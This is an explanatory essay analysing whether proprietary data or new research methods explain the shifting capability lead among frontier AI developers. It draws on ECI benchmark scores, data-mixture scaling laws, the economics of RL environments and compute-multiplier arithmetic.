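# Data or research: what changes the lead between frontier AI developers, and what follows for specialisation

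## How frontier models are made and what it means to lead

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies often overtake one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many tests. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it had set a new overall record of 174, five points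 above Astra.

OpenAI pulled ahead in September, but not in software, for reasons that are unclear. It may have had training material for mathematics that Anthropic lacked, while Anthropic had better material for software. It may have found a better training method that improved its models in every field, and still trail in software because it started further behind there. Or it may simply have used more computing power. The answer matters for specialisation, meaning lasting differences between developers in the fields where their models are best. Each company might keep a field of its own, or one company after another might be best at nearly everything for a while.

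### The training stages and their inputs

A language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers that can do nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large and varied collection of text through it. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) formally describes this as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to those tokens. The resulting model has broad knowledge of the world but does not reliably follow instructions.

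Mid-training continues the same prediction exercise, but uses high-quality text relevant to the tasks the developer cares about instead of text in bulk. According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the aim is to prepare the model for the reinforcement learning that follows. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to treat mid-training as a separate stage.

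Post-training adapts the model to particular uses. It usually starts by training the model to predict good answers to example requests. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the older form, the scores come from a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. In the newer form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule compares the output with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains. For a programming task, the check might involve running the code against tests. Developers package such tasks, along with the automatic checks and the tools the model may use, into what the industry calls RL environments.

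Each stage uses computing power, data and methods. Developers need computing power for the final training run, but most of what AI companies spend on it goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Computing power also matters after training, when a model can work at greater length before it answers. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 40% of a set of mock maths competition problems without extended thinking and 69% with it. Data includes the pretraining text, the worked examples and the RL environments. Methods include the design of the network, the learning algorithm, and the order and proportions in which a developer uses its training data. Researchers often express the value of a new method as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computing power needed to reach a given capability.

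Data and methods are hard to separate cleanly. For example, a procedure for generating practice problems is a method, but the problems it generates are data. A workable convention is to count as data any finished collection of text or tasks that one company could hand to another, and as methods the knowledge of how to produce and use that collection.

### What counts as a lead

A developer has the overall lead when its model scores highest on a measure that combines many kinds of task. It has a domain lead when its model is best in one field, whatever its rank elsewhere. A lead change happens when one developer's model replaces another's at the top of a stated measure. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 lead changes on the ECI since February 2024.

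The "stated measure" matters in that definition because different measures can give different leaders. In September, the testing company Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53 points on its own index (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), whereas Epoch AI had Astra ahead. The two models also tied on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. OpenAI claimed the state of the art in software engineering in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but Lee has Astra three points behind in that field. These statements can all be true at once, since "software engineering" covers many skills and each index samples them differently.

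A developer can lead in some domains without leading overall. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the model ranked second overall, behind Fable 5.2, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it ranked first in scientific research workflows, building interactive 3D scenes (1318 points to 1271) and directing robots (79 to 75).

A lead is also only relative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

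Public rankings mostly compare released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses public models for the evaluation group METR and finds that they are getting harder to measure. Developers may have stronger models in-house. Epoch AI points out that well-funded companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, and Astra went to a limited set of organisations first. A lead change on a public index therefore marks the date of a release, which may come months after the model was built. The company that has just lost first place may already have a better model that it has not released. This is a problem for both explanations, because they concern what companies can train rather than when they release it.

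### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A single test can tell models apart only over a limited range. If it is too hard, every model scores near zero; once it is too easy, they all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many tests into one long scale by assuming that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the difficulty of the benchmark (a standard test). The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and a together, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided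 that other models' scores link those benchmarks.

The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Predictions stay the same if ten is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes halved. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like a thermometer. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Over that twenty-point gap, the share of the mock competition problems solved rose from 7% to 87%, and the share of the far harder FrontierMath problems solved rose from 1% to 25%.

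A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to enter the index, and it ranks highly by doing well on the difficult ones. Epoch AI also computes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. Astra's 170 in mathematics means that it does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compressing a model into one number loses information. How far a single general ability underlies benchmark scores is a separate question. Among older models, for example, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both scored near 114 in figures from Epoch AI, yet they solved 54% and 84%, respectively, of the same set of grade-school word problems. At the frontier, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark, while on a benchmark that involves images,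 several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. These departures from predicted scores are at least as informative about why leads arise as the headline score.

The scores are also estimates, and the gaps between leading models are often small compared with the error. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but their plausible ranges are 151.5 to 158.4 and 149.0 to 157.0, so the evidence barely supports naming a leader. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-founded uncertainty and allows direct comparisons. This let Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 99% probability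 that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had described Astra and Opus 5.5 as sharing the top spot in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Scores also change because Epoch AI refits the whole model as results come in. Astra's score was 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 by November.

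### Two explanations, and computing power

According to the data explanation, a developer leads because it has training data that its rivals lack or have not paid for. A company that has commissioned thousands of well-checked programming tasks will have the better programming model, but its lead will be limited roughly to the kinds of work those tasks cover. Each company will therefore lead in the areas where it has collected the most data.

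If research explains changes in the lead, companies get ahead through new methods that raise all capabilities together. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company completes a promising piece of research, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead, and then the others work out what it did, replicate it and catch up. While only one company has the new method, it should lead in nearly every capability.

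Computing power is the other candidate, and a strong one. Epoch AI regards it as the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier at all. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports on an analysis of 809 language models in which scale alone accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Scale explains well why a small company trails a large one, but it explains less well why two rich companies trade first place every few months, unless their computing budgets also keep overtaking each other.

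In their pure forms the three make different predictions.

| Source of the lead | How broad the lead is | How long it lasts | How rivals catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confined to the fields the data covers | Until rivals obtain comparable data; possibly years if they cannot | Buying or collecting similar data |
| Research | Nearly every field at once | Until rivals work out the method and retrain | Published clues, hiring, independent rediscovery |
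| Computing power | Nearly every field at once | As long as the difference in capacity | Building or renting capacity, or using less of it more efficiently |

The breadth of a lead can help distinguish data from research and computing power as its cause, but it can't distinguish research from computing power. Even for data the test is imperfect, because training on one field may improve performance in others (known as transfer), and some research methods help with only one kind of task. The time rivals need to catch up is also informative. Even a company that understood a competitor's innovation on the day of release would need a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, takes three months.

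A company can also catch up through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a rival's model. This fits every row of the table, because the company acquires part of the rival's ability wherever that ability came from. When distillation closes a gap, we therefore learn little about what opened it.

### Swapping data and methods

Saying that a lead is "driven by" data or research is vague unless we say how far the follower would catch up if it had the leader's data or methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scores 170, the follower scores 160, and both have the same computing power. If the follower retrained with all of the leader's data, including its RL environments, but none of its methods, it would score 166, closing 60% of the gap. If it instead retrained with the leader's methods but none of its data, it would score 163, closing 30%. Data is therefore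 the larger driver of the lead in this example.

The shares need not add up to 100%. In this example, the last tenth of the gap closes only when the follower has both the data and the methods, and that portion can be much larger. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* describes OctoThinker, a project that took Meta's Llama models, which had responded poorly to reinforcement learning, and mid-trained them on suitable data. Reinforcement learning then brought them level with Alibaba's Qwen models in mathematical reasoning. In an extreme case of this kind, data alone and methods alone might each lift the follower from 160 to 161, and the remaining 80% of the gap would close only with both. The shares can also add up to more than 100%. If the leader's data and methods happen to fix the same weakness, either alone might lift the follower to 168, and the shares would total 160%.

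When data and methods interact, how much of the gap each one closes depends on which the follower gets first. In an extreme case, data closes a tenth of the gap if it comes before the methods and nine tenths if it comes after. A Shapley decomposition, the technique behind the MIT figures, averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders, so it would credit data with half. The resulting shares always sum to 100%, but they don't show that a follower who bought only the data would have closed just a tenth of the gap.

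Computing power is a third possible swap between the leader and the follower. If the leader has more of it, the follower may stay behind even with both the leader's data and its methods.

The test is more informative field by field than on an overall score. If data explains the lead, giving a rival the leader's programming data should close the gap in programming but leave the gap in biology, for example, about the same. If research explains it, giving the rival the leader's methods should narrow both gaps. No two rivals are going to run this experiment. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* reposts the nearest thing to it, a small-scale study of how much better data and better model recipes each improved pretraining between 2019 and 2025. But the study compares years and uses published recipes, whereas a lead is a difference between two companies at one moment, each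 with its own secret methods.

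## The data explanation and the sense in which data is zero-sum

The AI researcher Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), argues that data is becoming the main difference between frontier developers. Models improve when developers increase both model size and the amount of training data. Companies can keep buying chips, but Depue estimates that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text written by people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that frontier models already train on tens to hundreds of trillions, so the largest runs may be close to that limit. Reinforcement learning eased the shortage somewhat, because the web also held many maths and coding problems with checkable answers, but Depue thinks the hard ones are running short too.

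Most of the remaining data is in companies, archives, universities and people's heads. Developers must license it or pay experts to produce it. Depue estimates that they spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside vendors, not counting their own efforts, and expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030. One reader commented on the essay that companies with valuable data have little reason to sell it, and that many will insist on terms under which the AI developer keeps none of it. If owners refuse every developer, the data will be scarce, but no developer will gain a lead from that scarcity.

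Another objection is that developers might find ways to need less data. Depue answers that progress on this is slow and unpredictable, and that no gain in efficiency can supply information that nobody has recorded. This answer is good for undocumented office procedures but weaker for mathematics, where a computer can generate new problems and check the solutions.

Depue argues that frontier models have felt alike until now because they trained on substantially the same internet, and that they should diverge as each developer moves to data that only it has. The examples are OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, which Depue credits to focused collection of mid-training text, practice tasks and RL environments, "with dedicated research teams". But a research team that spends a year on mathematics will produce methods as well as data, so the examples don't show whether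 data or research produced the leads. The earlier resemblance between models is ambiguous too, since developers also shared published methods and could learn from one another's outputs.

Some evidence supports the idea that the differences now arise after pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. Developers use most of the tasks they buy in post-training. But OpenAI was also greatly increasing the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, so better data can't explain all of the gains.

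Depue concludes that data will be "a major moat", meaning a lasting advantage, whereas computing power is a commodity because everyone buys the same chips. But some developers buy more chips than others. The conclusion about data also doesn't follow from the premises, because data could cause most lead changes without giving a lasting advantage if rivals can obtain something equivalent within a few months.

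### Gaps in ability and gaps in data

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, the machine-learning researcher Leandro von Werra argues more broadly that models are good where data is plentiful and poor where it is missing. Early language models were good at recipes and advertisements, which are common on the web, but bad at programming and mathematics, for which good examples were sparse. Models improved quickly at programming once developers used more of the public record of software work, which contains 28 million repositories (project archives) and gains hundreds of millions of reviewed changes a year. They then improved at mathematics when developers gathered and generated mathematical text, up to a trillion tokens of it for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. Von Werra argues that models lag in science because papers report results but rarely the failed experiments and discussions behind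 them.

This pattern may also arise because code and mathematics are the fields where a computer can most easily check answers, which RLVR needs. Von Werra denies that coding succeeded because its problems are well structured, but the essay's explanation for science's slower progress includes the difficulty of checking as well as data, since testing a scientific claim often takes a physical experiment. A model's ability also doesn't always follow the data it has practised on. In one experiment in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a small Qwen model's score on a graduate-level science test from 43% to 58%, while practice on science questions raised it only to 54%.

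A bigger difficulty in using von Werra's argument to explain lead changes is that it compares fields rather than companies. Public repositories help explain why every developer's models are better at programming than at laboratory science, but because every developer can download them, they can't explain why one developer's models program better than another's. Data could explain that difference only if one developer had data its rivals lacked.

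Commissioned expert data is the obvious candidate, and Dwarkesh Patel describes how specific it is. Mercor and Surge, two companies that hire experts to produce training data, advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger reviews and consultants to write up template market research. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who complete examples, write marking criteria and explain their reasoning. If developers have to buy skills one at a time, paying for merger reviews would do little to improve a model's work on spreadsheets. But job listings only show what developers pay for, not how much the data improves a model or how far the improvement spreads to other skills.

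### Three meanings of "zero-sum"

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Data might be zero-sum in three ways:

- **Exclusive ownership:** one developer has data that its rivals cannot get.
- **A fixed training budget:** a token or practice task spent on code is not spent on mathematics.
- **Limited money and staff:** a company that pays for one collection has less left for another.

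If each developer owned its data exclusively, developers would differ because they trained on different material. If their budgets were limited, they would differ even with the same material available to all of them, because each would have to choose what to do with it.

### Exclusive ownership

Most goods are rival, in the economist's sense that one person's use leaves less for others. If one person eats a kilogram of rice, nobody else can. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, point out that data is different, because any number of companies can use the same records at once. In their simplest model, which assumes identical companies, the data available to each one is

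D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Y is the data that each company generates, and N is the number of companies. A company may use a share x of its own data and a share x̃ of everyone else's. The weight α is how much a company's own data matters compared with other companies'. Nothing about data itself prevents x̃ from being 1, in which case every company uses everything and nobody has any less. Exclusive ownership makes x̃ zero, but someone has to impose it.

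Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data for fear that competitors will use it to displace them. This fits the AI industry well, because many developers can share a dataset but they can't all have a lead. Jones and Tonetti also think data may be easier to keep private than ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a company can encrypt a large dataset and monitor its use. If so, leads from data should last longer than leads from research.

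Keeping data exclusive costs money. In January 2026 Barber and Denain published an FAQ on RL environments with Epoch AI, based on conversations and correspondence with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Two founders independently told them that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A premium of that size makes sense if the vendor could otherwise sell the same tasks to four or five customers. A buyer could instead spend the price of 1,000 exclusive tasks on roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tasks that rivals can also buy.

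Many developers pay the premium. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups selling environments and report that most of the startups they name sell under exclusive contracts. Almost all have fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Anthropic is often a startup's first customer and sometimes advises on how to build the environments. Yet Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wants many vendors so that environments become a cheap commodity. That would lower Anthropic's costs, but presumably its rivals' costs too.

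The larger vendors serve several developers. Surge sells to leading American companies. Kourabi and Patel believe it also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to these environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor describes expanding with "all of the frontier labs".

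Developers that share a vendor don't necessarily share data, because the vendor can make different tasks for each customer. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, Sean Cai describes developers that have their own environments and ask vendors for material to their own specification. Still, the next customer can presumably draw on the same experts and on what the vendor's managers have learned about making good tasks.

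Developers seem to guard information about which data they want, as well as the data itself. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest data contractors, several other developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain give secrecy about training priorities as one reason developers build environments in-house. When Mercor had a security breach in 2026, DevX reported that major developers were investigating and that the worry was that the breach might have exposed material about training methods and data handling. Knowing what to collect is a method rather than data, and it can spread when people talk or change jobs.

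An exclusive contract covers particular tasks, not the skill they teach, so a rival that learns which skill is worth having can commission its own tasks. For programming, it can often make them automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project whose software filtered 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories down to 21,336 usable tasks with tests. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. Mathematics is also a difficulty for Depue's argument, since Barber and Denain describe maths tasks as relatively easy to produce. But very hard problems may be scarcer, and a leading model needs them because a model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

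Data that comes from a company's own products is harder to replace. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Drive, and its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. It has also made products such as Gmail harder to scrape, which hinders anyone trying to replicate them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' activity into training tasks. A rival can't simply hire experts to recreate years of other people's work, so Depue's case for a lasting advantage is strongest here. But Kourabi and Patel describe Google's use of its users' behaviour for training as still to come, held up by internal politics as well as technical barriers.

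Even exclusive data leaks to some extent through distillation. Von Werra and Dwarkesh Patel agree with Depue that data drives progress, but they conclude from this leakage that competitors will catch up quickly.

### A fixed training budget

If every developer had the same data, each would still have to decide how much of each kind to use. This choice, called the data mixture, is a set of weights, one for every domain, such as 0.2 for code and 0.1 for encyclopaedia articles. The weights add up to one, so raising the weight on code lowers the weight on at least one other domain.

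Developers often set the weights by trial and error, which is expensive for large models. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, used small models to fit a formula instead:

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the kind of text the developer cares about. N is now the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and h₁ to hₖ are the weights on the k domains. The experiments determine the remaining constants. C₁ is large if text from the first domain helps the model to predict the target text, even when the two are of different kinds. For example, if mathematical text helps with code, moving some of the budget from code to mathematics will weaken the model's programming less than one might expect.

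Shukor and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of seven text sources. Its predictions for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were off by 0.3% to 4.5% on average, depending on the source. They then calculated the weights that would minimise the loss for a given target.

To test the results, they trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each, all from the same seven sources. For one model, they weighted the sources to best predict a small, high-quality set of instructions and answers. That model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model trained on the sources in their natural proportions scored 25%, the same as guessing, but did slightly better on difficult school science questions, with 43% to the other model's 40%. Two developers with identical data and computing power could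 evidently build models with different strengths.

Domains compete, according to Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, because a model has room for only so many skills. They assume that all domains share basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, but that each also has rare skills of its own. Training favours the skills that reduce the loss most, so a higher weight on code makes rare coding skills more worth learning than rare mathematical ones. For each domain i,

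Lᵢ ≈ cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of the domain's skills that the model learns, and the model's size limits the total across domains. The second term shrinks as the model sees more tokens from the domain. That number is D times hᵢ, so a developer can halve a domain's weight without harm if it doubles the total number of tokens, D. Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 models, each with a billion parameters and a different mixture of 17 domains. For mixtures it had not been fitted to, its predicted losses were off by 1.5% on average, compared with 2.2% for the formula from Shukor and colleagues.

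A simplified example shows what a larger model changes. It has two equally difficult domains, code and mathematics, ignores their shared skills and the second term, and sets b to 1. A model with room for 100 skills learns 50 of each if the weights are equal. If the developer raises the weight on code to 75%, the model learns about 63 coding skills and 37 mathematical ones. A model with twice the room and the same 75% weight on code learns about 127 and 73, more of both than the smaller balanced model. It still learns fewer mathematical skills than a balanced model of its own size, which would learn 100 in each domain. But the difference in mathematical loss is half as large as between the two smaller models.

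Experiments with languages also suggest that size eases the trade-off. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages made the models worse at each one, but less so in larger models. The paper estimates that a developer can serve four times as many languages with no loss of quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, because training on one language also helps with others. But this takes about 3.8 times as much computing power, so a company with a fixed budget still faces the trade-off.

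*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly attributes the penalty to limited capacity and poor data rather than the number of languages. The exact figures may not hold for code and mathematics, which may have more or less in common than two languages do. The models in all these experiments are also much smaller than frontier models, and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) warns that the mixture that looks best in a run with little data may not be the best at full scale.

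In reinforcement learning, developers have to divide practice between fields. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes mixing reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage, with the share of coding and agent tasks growing over time. MiniMax mixes them because training on agent tasks alone risks erasing other abilities. Practice also takes more computing power in some fields than in others. In *To Mix or To Merge*, 400 training steps took 6,404 hours of chip time for coding, more than five times the 1,141 hours for science.

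In the same experiment, the researchers found little conflict between fields. They trained five specialist models, one each in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using tools, and one generalist in all five. The generalist scored 81% on a 2024 maths competition, compared with 78% for the maths specialist, and 63% on a coding test, compared with 65% for the coding specialist. The generalist trained for 1,000 steps in total and each specialist for 400, so the generalist had on average about half as much practice in each field.

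*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a different result for mathematics and open-ended chat. Models trained on a mixture of the two consistently did worse than the best specialist models, at proportions ranging from one-to-nine to nine-to-one. The most likely reason for the difference is that mathematics has more in common with coding than with chat. If so, a developer choosing between coding and mathematics would have little reason to give up either.

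A fixed training budget is also in tension with the scarcity in Depue's argument. Code displaces mathematics in training only if the developer has more good data than it has the compute to train on. A developer with spare compute but too little data can add new coding tasks and keep all its maths tasks, at least until the model reaches its capacity. As the shortage gets worse, exclusive data therefore matters more and the mixture matters less. Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of fresh text in every domain, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality sources.

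### Limited money and staff

A developer has to decide what to collect before it can train on anything. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of one RL task at $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a good one of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Training on those tasks could cost even more. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power per task, which would come to $1.2 billion for 500,000 tasks.

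These are large sums, but the leading companies spend far more on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026, while Depue's figure for the whole industry's spending with data vendors is $7 billion. Depue expects developers to invest as much in data as in computing power, which would make the choice between fields harder than it is now.

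Limited money doesn't currently seem to force the richest companies to choose one field. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI outspends Anthropic and many other developers on data because it is expanding in many areas at once. It has bought hundreds of replica websites to train ChatGPT Agent, as well as large amounts of mathematical and coding data. Anthropic still concentrates on coding but has been moving into computer use and biology. Depue gives a reason to concentrate on one field, which is that the last improvements can be the most valuable. A dataset that raises performance by 1% may be worth a great deal if it takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it.

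Good staff are harder to add than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up was "the number one bottleneck", and that finding experts was easier than managing them. Staff have to check that contractors aren't handing in AI-written answers and that models can't get a high score without doing the task. A team that can judge programming tasks can't necessarily judge medical or legal ones, so a company may well pull ahead first in the field where it has the best people. Developers are trying to loosen this constraint. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has recruited tutors for its models since it launched.

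## The research explanation and when one advance improves everything

Two companies with the same text, tasks and chips can still get different amounts of learning out of them. According to the research explanation, this is where leads come from. The argument runs:

1. Some methods change how a model learns or computes, rather than what it learns about.
2. A method of this kind raises many capabilities together.
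3. The company that discovers it has it to itself for a time.
4. That company therefore leads in nearly every field until others catch up.

YaRN, a technique for handling long documents, is a small example of such a method. A model trained mostly on short texts normally does badly with long ones. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes how YaRN turns what the model learned from short texts into a good starting point for long ones, so the model needs much less additional training. Nothing in the technique is specific to law or programming, so it should help with both long contracts and long programs. But YaRN is public, so it can't give any one company a lead.

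In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for looking for general methods. He said a company can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but finding the next paradigm matters much more, because the company that finds it also comes to understand the research directions around it. If he is right, that company keeps some of its advantage after rivals copy the original idea. But Chen has an obvious interest in presenting research as OpenAI's strength.

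### What a better method is worth

A method that saves computing power is the clearest case of one advance raising many capabilities at once, because it should have the same effect as spending more on training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending more on training improves results across a wide range of tasks. In the essay's illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method with a compute multiplier of 2 would reach 40% for $5 million. A company that still spent $10 million would in effect be training with $20 million, and on this curve its model would solve about 46%.

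Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and very occasionally about 10. Companies put the savings into more capable models rather than cheaper ones. Small multipliers compound, so four of 1.2 combine to slightly more than 2. A lead built from many small improvements may be harder to copy than one built on a single idea, because a rival has to rediscover each improvement.

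The size of a multiplier can be converted into time. Suppose that a company finds an advance worth a factor m, while its rivals' methods improve by a factor r each year. After t years the rivals have gained a factor of r^t, so they match the advance when r^t = m. That gives

t = ln(m) / ln(r)

The answer depends heavily on r. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) describes an older estimate of 3, based on data on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Byrnes thinks such figures mix several kinds of progress, and estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes admits to having no experience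 training language models.

| Yearly improvement (r) | Lead if m = 1.5 | Lead if m = 3 | Lead if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 18.5 months | 50 months | 105 months |
| 3 | 4.4 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.7 months | 7.4 months | 15 months |

The top row probably overstates how long leads last, even if Byrnes is right about learning algorithms. A rival can close the gap with a different kind of improvement from the one that opened it, such as better data or more chips. For instance, if r is 3 and the rival also doubles its computing power every year, its combined rate is 6, and a threefold advance gives a lead of 7.4 months instead of 12.

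The formula gives a delay, not the date when the lead ends. With r at 6, a rival reaches the leader's present level in 7.4 months, but by then the leader will normally have improved too. If both improve at the same rate, the rival stays 7.4 months behind until it copies the advance or finds one that the leader lacks.

Copying can greatly shorten the delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Developers of such models can borrow published ideas and distil stronger models, so this is closer to the rate for rivals that imitate. At that rate, a threefold advance puts a developer only three to five months ahead.

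### How reasoning models learn

The best recent test of the research explanation is the reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Chen recalls that the bet on reasoning was very unpopular when OpenAI made it, because pretraining and existing post-training were working well.

RLVR starts with a pretrained model and a problem whose answer a computer can check. Suppose the problem is from a maths competition and the answer is 204. The model makes eight attempts, each with a long chain of thought and a final answer, and a program compares each answer with 204. If three are right, training adjusts the model to make the text of those three attempts more likely and the text of the other five less likely. Training repeats this process over a very large number of problems.

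RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument. Over many problems, though, training reinforces the habits that tend to produce right answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes some of these habits, including noticing and correcting mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones, and trying another approach when the first isn't working. They are useful well beyond mathematics, which is the main reason to expect RLVR to improve models broadly.

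OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its earlier model:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a maths competition | 9% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |
| Graduate-level physics | 60% | 93% |
| Graduate-level chemistry | 40% | 65% |
| Graduate-level biology | 62% | 69% |
| MMMU, questions with images | 69% | 78% |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 88% | 91% |

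The improvement was broad, since o1 did better than GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it was very uneven. GPT-4o scored about the same in physics and biology, and o1 improved on it by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. Physics questions probably involve more calculation, and biology questions more recall, which longer thinking does little to help. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that in open-ended tasks, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but preferred GPT-4o's for "personal writing".

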